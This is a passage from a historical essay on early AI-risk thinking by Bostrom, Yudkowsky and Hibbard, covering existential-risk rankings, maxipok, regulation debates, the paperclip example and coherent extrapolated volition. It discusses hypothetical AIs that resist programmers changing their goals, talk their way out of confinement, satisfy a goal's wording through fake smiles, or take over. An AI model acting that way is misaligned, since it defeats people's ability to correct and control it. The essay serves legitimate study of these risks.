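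In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a very small part of what would have been possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation develops and then gradually loses what people value. Bostrom imagined digital minds that can copy themselves almost instantly and compete for resources. Those that spend time on play or other unproductive activities lose ground to those that don't, and such activities eventually disappear.

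He listed eleven bangs, five crunches, four shrieks and three whimpers, and each list includes an entry for something unforeseen. The bangs, in his order, are these:

| Rank | Bang | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Someone releases self-replicating robots the size of bacteria, which destroy the biosphere |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | An all-out war kills everyone, directly or through the collapse that follows |
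| 3 | Simulation shutdown | Our world is a computer simulation, and it stops running |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | A machine with mistaken goals annihilates humankind |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | A tyrant, terrorist or lunatic makes a doomsday virus |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology | Replicating robots escape control ("gray goo") |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | |
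| 8 | Physics disasters | A particle-accelerator experiment destroys the Earth, or more |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | A pandemic kills everyone |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | A body more than a kilometre across hits the Earth |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | The Earth heats up as Venus may have done |

Bostrom said he had tried to rank the bangs "roughly" by how likely each was to cause extinction, and that he meant the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm assertion. He left out supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and several other foreseeable hazards because he considered them too unlikely to cause human extinction.

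The list depends heavily on what Bostrom took seriously. He ranked the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down above AI, though many readers would not have listed it. He defended the entry by saying that nobody had refuted the argument for it and that leaving it out would be dishonest. That policy is consistent, but it means the ranking includes both nuclear war, for which the weapons already existed, and a danger that rests on a philosophical argument. AI was somewhere in between, since computers existed but superintelligent ones did not.

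### Two short entries on AI

The entry on badly programmed superintelligence is about ninety words long. Bostrom writes that people might give the first superintelligence goals that lead it to annihilate humanity, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". For example, they might mistakenly turn a subgoal into a supergoal. If they asked it to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

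The second entry among the shrieks, flawed superintelligence, describes in one sentence a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given.

These entries leave out almost everything a sceptic would ask about. Bostrom assumed in passing that the machine would be powerful, and he did not explain how competent programmers would confuse a subgoal with a supergoal, or why they couldn't notice the mistake and switch the machine off. He gave nanotechnology much more space, explaining why the weapon should be easier to build than the defence, why the technology would be hard to regulate, and how two armed rivals might each gain by striking first.

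The paper describes an intelligence explosion in its entry on uploads, which ranks first among the shrieks. An upload is a human mind copied from a brain into a computer. Bostrom imagined one improving itself to superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed roughly as they were. It could then prevent anyone else from uploading, and the future would reflect one person's preferences. The same reasoning would have supported the AI entries, but he did not repeat it there.

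AI is also hard to place in the scheme. Bostrom classified a superintelligence that kills everyone and carries on calculating as a bang, which requires Earth-originating intelligent life to die out. But the superintelligence is itself intelligent and came from Earth, so under a literal reading of the definition this outcome is a shriek, or perhaps not a disaster at all if one values what the machine does next. Bostrom recognized part of this problem in a footnote, where he decided that a superintelligence that held humanity back indefinitely would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity.

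In another footnote, Bostrom gave an extremely low probability to the film scenario in which humans fight a conventional war against robots about as intelligent as they are. He thought a superintelligence could do exactly what its makers wanted and still ruin the future. If a small group controlled the first superintelligence, they could choose its goals, and he listed the resulting world under repressive global regimes. In 2003, a critic of the Singularity Institute made this danger his main complaint.

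### How the two works cite each other

In his main AI entry, Bostrom referred readers to version 0.9 of *Creating Friendly AI* for further analysis. He cited it again in an appendix, where he suggested that a friendly superintelligence might prevent a whimper by coordinating everyone who would otherwise compete.

Yudkowsky cited Bostrom in return. Near the start of his policy chapter, he quoted Bostrom's definition of existential risk, added that most forms of unfriendly AI would be a bang, and reported that badly programmed superintelligence was "number four out of eleven" on a list "sorted by probability". The edition now in circulation dates Bostrom's paper to 2002, a year after version 1.0 came out. That edition's reference list also includes a web page checked in November 2012, so an editor probably updated the references. Yudkowsky had probably seen Bostrom's paper in draft.

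Bostrom and Yudkowsky also used nearly the same example. Bostrom's calculating device is Yudkowsky's Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, except that Bostrom doesn't name the problem. He used the example to illustrate the danger, while Yudkowsky had raised it to answer a sceptic.

Bostrom ranked AI but did not explain how the failure would come about, and he referred readers to Yudkowsky for an explanation. Yudkowsky described failures at length without estimating their likelihood, and he referred readers to Bostrom's rank. When he quoted it, he left out "roughly" and the remark about a basis for discussion, which made the rank look firmer than Bostrom had meant. Neither work gives a probability for an AI catastrophe.

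### How Bostrom arrived at 25%

Bostrom distinguished a direct and an indirect way of estimating humanity's chances. The direct way is to give each specific disaster a probability and subtract the sum from one:

chance of success = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Adding the probabilities of separate disasters gives the correct total only if each possible future counts towards a single disaster. Five independent dangers with a 10% chance each add up to 50%, but the chance of avoiding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the real risk is about 41%. Bostrom didn't discuss this, and didn't need to, because he never gave individual probabilities. Instead, he ranked the dangers and made a few comparisons between groups. To him, a crunch seemed much less likely than a bang, for instance, and the shrieks seemed to have substantial probability.

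The indirect way starts from general facts about the world rather than guesses about the details of future technology. One such fact is that nobody has seen any sign of extraterrestrial life. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must therefore almost never happen. The economist Robin Hanson called this step the Great Filter. Humanity may have been lucky enough to pass it already, for example when the first cells formed, but if it lies ahead, most civilisations as advanced as ours probably destroy themselves. Bostrom thought the evidence from evolution was consistent with a filter in the past, so he could conclude little from the argument. He added that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy.

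Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose natural disasters sterilise 999 of every 1,000 planets like the Earth. Any observers would still live on one of the surviving planets, and would see the same unbroken record of survival as if all such planets were safe.

The Doomsday argument uses similar reasoning to reach a much gloomier conclusion. If you think of yourself as a random draw from all the people who will ever live, you are more likely to be born this early if few people come after you. Bostrom had written about this argument at length. He thought it might be sound in theory but that its conditions did not hold in our case, so he did not rely on it.

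He gave more weight to his own simulation argument, which leaves three possibilities: we will almost certainly never reach a posthuman stage, almost no posthuman civilisation contains people who run many simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. He called the argument pessimistic because it rules out many of the futures people hope for, though only the first possibility is directly about disaster.

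Finally, Bostrom suggested correcting for what he called good-story bias. People encounter depictions of the future mostly in fiction, and a film in which everyone suddenly dies would be dull. They may therefore find a war against robots more believable than a quick extinction, even if the extinction is much more likely. He admitted that the research on how people misjudge risk was mixed.

He then gave his only overall figure, saying that in his subjective opinion it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The 25% is a minimum for all four classes together. He set no deadline for it, although in the next paragraph he discussed risks over a couple of centuries or less. He said he had no room to explain in detail how the indirect arguments contributed to the figure, so readers can't check it by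 retracing his reasoning. He also said the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were about 1%, so his case for studying it doesn't depend on the larger figure.

The indirect arguments concern the total risk, not AI specifically. AI's place in the list came from Bostrom's judgement of the individual dangers. If AI is the fourth likeliest bang, three others are at least as likely, so AI can account for at most a quarter of the probability of all bangs. If all the risk came from bangs, a total of 25% would put the probability of extinction by AI at no more than 6.25%, and a total of 60% would put it at no more than 15%. In either case it could be far lower. These figures leave out the separate AI shriek. Bostrom did not do this arithmetic, and the range is too wide to credit him with any particular estimate for AI in 2002.

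### Maxipok

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Since nobody can rule out extinction entirely, it is among the worst possible outcomes of every action, and following maximin would mean we should all enjoy ourselves while we still can.

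The argument for maxipok is about stakes, and it became more explicit later. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, assumed that a billion people could live on the Earth at a time for another billion years, which allows for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. He renamed the four classes human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. On those assumptions, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth:

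10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

By this calculation, a reduction in risk too small for anyone to measure is worth a hundred million lives. The result depends on counting possible future people as fully as living ones, which many moral philosophers reject. It also makes estimates of tiny reductions in risk enormously important, although these are the hardest to check.

Maxipok has a further weakness even for those who accept the arithmetic. The rule treats every okay outcome alike, so it ignores how good the future is once disaster has been avoided. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) separates the two effects of an action. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, with x for the action and b for doing nothing useful. The gain from the action is then:

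(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The left-hand term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand term is the benefit of making the surviving future better. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by terrorists with bioweapons from 1% to nothing, but would also make civilisation 5% worse for ever through permanent authoritarian control. If the future is otherwise worth 1, the gain is:

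0.01 × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, although the world would be better off without it. The rule works well if nearly all futures are either excellent or almost worthless, because then there is little to gain by improving a future that is already okay. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful in that case. His category of shrieks makes such a neat division harder to believe, because a dictator with a superintelligence could produce almost anything between a very good world and a terrible one.

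### Bostrom's advice to governments

In 2002, Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. He called first for more research, and thought a million dollars could vastly increase the amount being done. He also wanted countries to agree to share the costs of prevention, since a national ban achieves little if a less careful country goes ahead.

Bostrom was prepared to accept force if persuasion failed. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just made an assembler, a machine that can build a wide range of objects atom by atom. In his scenario, dangerous replicators look much easier to build than any defence against them, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too because most of the research is public. Bostrom wanted the responsible countries to restrict the technology for a time and monitor its use closely. He thought they should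 put pressure on any country that refused to join and, as a last resort, attack it, using no more force than necessary and perhaps compensating its people afterwards. He argued that developing assemblers without regulation would itself be an act of aggression that endangered the world more than firing several nuclear missiles at random.

Bostrom did not apply this reasoning to AI. For most technologies he favoured differential technological development, which means slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the ones that protect against them. He thought people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that they could influence the order in which technologies arrive. In his view, vaccines should come before engineered viruses, and defences against replicators should come before the replicators are widely available.

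Bostrom wanted to speed up superintelligence, among other technologies, even though he ranked it fourth among the ways to go extinct. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually. A superintelligence could help build defences against nanotechnology, but developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He saw one possible exception, since nanotechnology would make uploading much easier and some people might prefer to reach superintelligence that way.

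To illustrate what the argument depends on with invented numbers, suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology carries a 20% risk that falls to 2% if a superintelligence is there to help.

- Superintelligence first: 1 − (0.90 × 0.98) = 11.8%
- Nanotechnology first: 1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 28%

Superintelligence should clearly come first. But suppose extra years of safety research would cut the risk from superintelligence from 30% to 5%.

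- Superintelligence first: 1 − (0.70 × 0.98) = 31.4%
- Nanotechnology first: 1 − (0.80 × 0.95) = 24%

The order reverses if waiting would make superintelligence less dangerous. Bostrom was right that its dangers would have to be faced eventually, but that doesn't mean they would be equally large whenever that happened. In 2002 he gave no argument that waiting would not reduce them.

He has since given waiting much more attention. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only the interests of people now alive. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. With a probability x that launching it kills everybody at once, launching immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching if:

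(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. When Bostrom allowed for safety research that gradually lowers the risk, many versions of his model favoured moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. These results leave out future generations, who were the main reason for maxipok, and he left analysis that includes them for later work. He still thinks superintelligence would protect people from other dangers.

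### Why Yudkowsky opposed regulation

Yudkowsky used almost the same argument about order in chapter 6 of *Creating Friendly AI*. He argued that success with AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI, so Friendly AI was the best challenge to face first. He also made an argument about delay, which Bostrom had not.

The more computing power is available, the less clever a researcher has to be to build an AI. But making the AI Friendly takes understanding, which faster computers do not obviously supply. In 2001, he thought anyone brilliant enough to build an AI would probably be brilliant enough to make it Friendly. If the world waited, someone less capable, such as an ordinary good programmer, might be able to build one, and eventually someone might do so by accident.

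Yudkowsky predicted that even a rushed project would spend less than a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a rival that neglected it would gain no great advantage. He made an exception for a world with so much computing power that people could evolve an AI instead of designing it. Friendliness would then be harder and take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would win. He wrote that humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred.

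Modern AI looks more like the exception. Its developers rely on automated training with vast amounts of computing power, though not literally on evolution, and they can't determine the resulting goals by inspecting the system. This considerably weakens Bostrom's case for haste, which depends on the first developers to succeed understanding what they had built.

His objections to regulation hold up better. He expected Congress to choose rules that sounded absolute, such as unbreakable commands like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics. He thought lawmakers would probably see the AI's ability to revise its goals as a loophole, although in his design it was the main protection against the programmers' mistakes. He also doubted that an inspector could verify compliance. A law can require programmers to write modular code, but someone who doesn't understand modularity will write code that only looks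 modular. Similarly, nobody could prove in court that programmers had been honest with themselves about what they told the AI. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the subject.

Yudkowsky was harsher about relinquishment, the proposal to give up a technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy had written in *Wired* in 2000 that "we" must relinquish AI and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He argued that computers would keep improving, putting AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then small groups, then a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that anyone who believed in worldwide relinquishment should try it on nuclear weapons first.

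He thought that relinquishment attracted people because they could not bear to accept any risk. They would rather have a 5% chance of escaping altogether and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk than the certainty of facing a 20% risk. The first option carries a total risk of 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90), more than four times as high. The comparison is fair if a ban is that unlikely to work and that harmful when it fails, but he invented both figures, and a supporter of relinquishment would dispute them.

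He recommended choosing which technology should arrive first and supporting its development. Each additional supporter of a good project helps a little, whereas a ban does no good until it has a great deal of political power behind it. This was the Singularity Institute's own strategy, so the advice amounted to helping organisations like his.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed that bans were unreliable and that superintelligence should come early, but they disagreed about who could be trusted to make the world safer. Both saw a lack of unity among nations, and Bostrom concluded that a powerful coalition might have to impose unity. Yudkowsky put his hopes in the researchers because he expected the most advanced projects to attract the brightest people.

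### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that this trust was misplaced. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called the Institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. The owners would choose the AIs' values, and whatever their scientists preferred, corporations would want profit and governments would want political and military power. In his view, only a strong public movement, acting through elected government and a regulatory agency, could make them build AIs that served everyone.

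He also pointed out that the Institute's guidelines depended on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously. An organisation that wanted an AI to serve its own interests could define those words to suit itself.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day, 10 May, in an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. As for whose values the AI should have, he wrote, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that fairly represented humanity, while anyone who didn't would get something they had not intended and so would be fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

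Yudkowsky was worried about a single AI that rapidly improves itself. He thought Hibbard had in mind a powerful tool that improves gradually in many hands and whose morality a government inspector can assess. Yudkowsky conceded that the theory in *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete, but said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe if its researchers didn't already understand enough to write them themselves.

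This reply addresses the incompetent builder better than the selfish one. A company that can't control its AI gains nothing by choosing the goals, but one that can control it could choose selfish goals. Yudkowsky's only reason for expecting a generous choice was his belief that nobody capable of mastering the art would use it for something "so small and mean". Bostrom had been less confident, and listed rule by the owners of the first superintelligence among his shrieks. In an email under the same heading, Hibbard (2003) denied that he thought safe AI would be easy. He pointed to nuclear power, where people do expect government workers to judge whether a complicated design is safe. He wrote that regulation might fail, but that without a political movement unsafe AI was "a sure thing".

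On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged those who called for regulation to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome. He said that all of them had so far failed to do so. Hibbard (2003) answered three days later, while admitting that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement. His rule covered any machine that learned and could perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which was 25 times the speed of the supercomputer he gave as an example of where machine intelligence would first appear. The rule required any such machine to have human happiness as its only initial value and to recognise that happiness from faces, voices and body language.

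Hibbard proposed enforcing AI regulation through chip factories, because there are few of them even though chips are everywhere. Governments could require manufacturers to build in a mechanism that shuts down a powerful chip if someone uses it in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. The most powerful chips would go only to inspected computing centres. A strict version of the plan would reserve advanced AI for a government project like the one that built the atomic bomb. A looser version would let private projects operate under licence, with inspectors working inside their design teams. Treaties would extend the system to other countries, with an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Hibbard also listed ways the plan could fail, such as an AI reaching human intelligence on a ten-thousandth of the permitted computing power.

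Yudkowsky attacked the rule about happiness, writing that an AI could satisfy it with vast numbers of microscopic mannequins that looked happy. He added that democracy had "known bugs" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent machine would learn what really makes people happy, and that readers could decide for themselves whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute.

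Hibbard and Yudkowsky had each found the weak part of the other's position. Hibbard's rule about values was unsafe if a machine could satisfy its wording without making anyone happy, and his answer assumed that the machine would care about what lay behind the smiles. But Yudkowsky's objection didn't apply to the limits on chips, the licences or the inspectors, because those measures only require governments to find large computers, without anyone having to define a good goal.

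Hibbard (2005) made the same complaint about the Institute's next proposal in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. In the later *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he said he thought the political problems of AI safety were harder than the technical ones.

The Institute later changed its position. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the renamed institute, proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, with limits on training, tracking of chips and inspectors at computing centres. It omits any rule about what an AI should value, on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to align an advanced AI with human values.

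## 2003 to 2004: which goals to give a superintelligence

While Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about who should choose an AI's values, Bostrom, by then at Oxford, asked what those values should be. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he argued from how a machine with goals would behave, as Yudkowsky had in *Creating Friendly AI*. He did not rank or quantify the dangers.

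Bostrom argued that people cannot forecast the effects of superintelligence from the history of earlier inventions. He expected a superintelligence to speed up every other technology, because it would do research better than any person. Copying it would cost little more than the hardware, and it would make its own plans instead of waiting for instructions. He also thought it might arrive within days of the first machine of roughly human intelligence, because reaching human level seemed to him the harder part. He supported this with little more than citations to Vinge and a published debate about Vinge's ideas.

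### The paperclip example

Bostrom also held that a machine's motives need not resemble a person's. His example is a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The example takes up only two sentences, in separate parts of the paper.

In Bostrom's version, a well-meaning team makes a serious mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine's top goal becomes making as many paperclips as possible. Its intelligence does not lead it to prefer a better goal. It always has a use for more material, so it turns first the whole Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

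It also resists anyone who tries to change its goal. Suppose it expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps its goal, and a thousand if its programmers replace that goal with curing diseases. It compares the two futures only by counting paperclips, so it gives the cures no weight and will try to stop the programmers.

Bostrom offered this reasoning mainly as reassurance. He argued that someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend, so a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly. People often have no identifiable top goal and can drift, so he recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit one to make the argument apply. But by the same argument, a superintelligence would also keep a mistaken goal, which is the problem Yudkowsky had tried to solve in 2001.

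Asking for a fixed number of paperclips is an obvious repair, but it fails if nothing limits how certain the machine tries to be of its count. Burden and colleagues describe a later version in which the machine must make one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps counting and eventually turns the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

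### A philanthropic top goal

Bostrom proposed "friendliness" as the top goal, citing *Creating Friendly AI*. He left open how to define it, but thought that all humans and probably many other sentient creatures should get a significant share of the benefits. He reasoned that if the benefits were vast, even a tiny share would be enough for a very long and very good life, so there would be little reason to haggle over how to divide them. He again warned that builders might make the machine serve only themselves. He also warned of a false utopia that people would choose now but that would permanently lack something they needed.

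He also suggested that people would not have to spell everything out. They could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence. It could also help them work out what they meant by a request. This would help with a badly worded goal, but only if the machine already cared about what they meant.

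Two of the ten works in Bostrom's reference list are by Yudkowsky. Bostrom cited the second, *The AI-Box Experiment*, as preliminary evidence that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer could talk its way out. That evidence is weak because the experiment was a role-play in which a person played the AI. Bostrom cited his own 2002 paper only for the other existential risks that a superintelligence might reduce.

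At the end of the paper, Bostrom repeated his argument for facing superintelligence before nanotechnology. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". These aims conflict whenever care takes time, and he did not say how much delay would be worth accepting.

### Yudkowsky rejects his early work

When Bostrom published the paperclip example, Yudkowsky had only recently become sure that such a machine was possible. At sixteen he had decided that a powerful enough self-improving mind would turn out well without help. By 2001 he had moved only partway from that view and still treated Friendly AI as a precaution.

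Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, traces the change to a science-fiction story he was writing. It featured a device that narrowed down what could happen, though it was neither a mind nor a form of evolution. He realised that the device, human intelligence and natural selection all steer the future into a small range of outcomes, and he called anything that does so an optimization process. Such a process steers towards whatever goal it contains, whether or not that goal is wise. He concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and filled space with computers that had no programs to run.

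Yudkowsky dates this change of mind to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Until then he had planned to go ahead at full speed, and according to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He then decided that he was not ready to write code, and that even the most careful project available would not save anyone if its design was wrong. He kept most of his objections to government regulation but lost much of his faith in science and private industry as alternatives.

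He recalled this about six years later and admits he is unsure of the order of events. The institute did drop its programming language in 2003, which fits his account.

Yudkowsky gave up his early timetable, his confidence and his account of what Friendliness is, but he kept asking what happens if the programmers get the goal wrong, which was the question behind the 2001 remedies. In 2004 he wrote that he could see the foundations of his new proposal in his earlier work. His website calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which overstates how much his thinking changed.

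### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed defining Friendliness as whatever humanity would want under better conditions. He treated defining Friendliness as only one of three problems. Another was keeping a goal unchanged while the AI rewrites itself, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory. The hardest was finding a way to specify any goal that would not lead a superintelligence to wipe out humanity. One of his examples was an AI trained to make people smile, which has the same fault he had found in Hibbard's rule about happiness. He later developed the point into a distinction between technical and philosophical failure.

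Yudkowsky separated the definition of Friendliness from the technical work for the reason he had given Hibbard, that a team's intentions don't matter if it cannot control its AI. He also thought people preferred to discuss the definition because it was easier, just as explaining why you want to fly to London is easier than explaining how a Boeing 747 works. To discourage speculation about the resulting world, he announced that members of the SL4 mailing list would have to donate $10 to the institute to speculate for 48 hours.

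His claim that goal stability was relatively straightforward had little published support. Hibbard complained in 2005 that the institute had not published details of its plan to prove that an AI's goal would survive rewriting. He added that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent mathematical system of the relevant kind contains truths it cannot prove. This second complaint is weaker, because the theorem does not show that the proof the institute needed is impossible.

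Yudkowsky explained what the AI would extrapolate with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. The AI would model what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Fred might also want to kill Steve out of hatred, but believe that hatred never justifies killing and be horrified by the wish if he hated less. In that case, killing Steve is not part of his volition.

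Yudkowsky used three terms for how far to trust such an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. You would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now.

Wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement opposes them. This is not a simple majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gave no formula, but if each person in the larger group counts for 0.1 and each in the smaller group for 1, the totals per hundred people are:

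60 × 0.1 = 6 against 10 × 1 = 10

He wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand is a poor reason to make people eat it now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it.

The procedure was only a starting point, which he called the initial dynamic. Its main task was to work out what humanity would want to replace it with, and the replacement might not be an AI.

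### How much agreement is enough

Burden and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky never specified how much agreement coherence requires. Two days after writing the essay, he became less committed even to the rules above. He worried that a built-in need for compromise might make a poor first design too hard to replace.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should leave a matter alone where people disagreed about it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement that he edited, gives an example in which nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI would keep people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) also denies that the proposal requires everyone to agree about everything.

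Hibbard doubted that the extrapolation would converge, because any forecast of humanity covers many possible futures and a single volition might not fit them all. Yudkowsky had already proposed that if human wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should fail visibly and safely, for example by calling a programmer or shutting down. Hibbard replied that a safe shutdown would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous machine, which is a serious problem for a plan meant to protect the world from careless rivals.

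Yudkowsky expected agreement partly because people who hate each other want opposite things, so their wishes would cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone would add up. He also thought better information would settle disputes that rest on factual mistakes, but he had no evidence of how many disputes do. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle. If education turned the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, it is unclear whether it would have revealed his original wishes or replaced them.

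More recent writers have stopped looking for a common answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that there is a hidden goal AI must help humanity discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) keeps the concern for human flourishing but doesn't assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

### Whose wishes count

The first extrapolation would cover everyone alive at the time, and they would decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. Yudkowsky thought it would be wrong for programmers to give themselves extra votes. He imagined cautious al-Qaeda programmers wondering how to advise an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. They could not expect him to follow the Qur'an, so their best advice would be to include everyone, and Yudkowsky thought he should follow that advice himself.

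Including everyone does not guarantee a decent result. Yudkowsky conceded that if 80% of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. He refused to rule out these outcomes with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten. By contrast, *Position* (2026) holds that no extrapolated wish should override honesty. Otherwise, an AI would deceive people if it concluded that humanity would approve of some kindly deception.

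He also rejected extrapolating each person separately, because the programmers would have to permanently decide how those individuals could affect one another, whereas a collective could still vote to become individualist later. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and say only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers could try a different definition, up to three definitions in all. Picking one of three would give them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future, and he thought a team that needed more attempts was incompetent.

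Under this scheme, the welfare of animals depends on human concern for them. *CEV: a utilitarian critique* addresses people who assume that the extrapolation would solve problems such as wild-animal suffering. Its author later became more sympathetic to the proposal as a compromise between value systems, but still worried about what it would conclude. A reply on Arbital is that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent the harm.

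Thomas Cederborg showed that giving small groups this much influence can be disastrous. His target was a bargaining scheme of Bostrom's, in which a random participant becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose a good world is worth 1 to most people, and 1% of the population sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to its victims. If talks fail, each of the others can expect:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

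For the majority, that is worse than having nothing, so they would gain by giving up every resource in return for a promise not to create the hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and said that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not fit to implement the proposal. The same page recommends giving the first advanced AI a limited task and saving coherent extrapolated volition for a second AI.

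### Bostrom and Yudkowsky in 2004

Bostrom had suggested consulting people's idealised judgements a year before Yudkowsky made them the definition of Friendliness. Yudkowsky credited Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* with starting him on the idea, so it may not have come from Bostrom. By 2004 both argued that a superintelligence would keep whatever goal it had, and that its builders should make it serve everyone.

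Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew different conclusions from the permanence of a superintelligence's goals. Bostrom saw it as a reason to choose a good top goal and make it explicit, while Yudkowsky wanted a goal that humanity could revise. Bostrom thought other sentient creatures should probably get a share from the start, whereas Yudkowsky let the people whose wishes were extrapolated first decide those creatures' standing.

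They had also come to disagree about speed. Bostrom still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, but Yudkowsky would not begin to build one until he understood how to make it safe. He did not expect careless researchers to wait, so his plan still depended on the institute solving every technical problem before those researchers built a superintelligence.

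## 2008: Yudkowsky's chapter in Global Catastrophic Risks

Yudkowsky had made his case mostly in web documents and on mailing lists. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), published by Oxford University Press, brought it to a wider academic audience. The book also included chapters by specialists on more familiar disasters, with William Napier writing on comets and asteroids, Edwin Kilbourne on pandemics and Joseph Cirincione on nuclear war. Martin Rees, who had put Vinge at the edge of the "visionary fringe", wrote the foreword.

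The editors set a lower threshold than extinction. Baum (2009) explained in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* that they counted an event as a global catastrophe if it caused roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. They placed AI under "unintended consequences", between pandemics and a chapter in which the physicist Frank Wilczek argued that particle accelerators pose no credible danger. Baum was glad that they included AI and nanotechnology, which he called "exotic" risks without strong institutional support for research.

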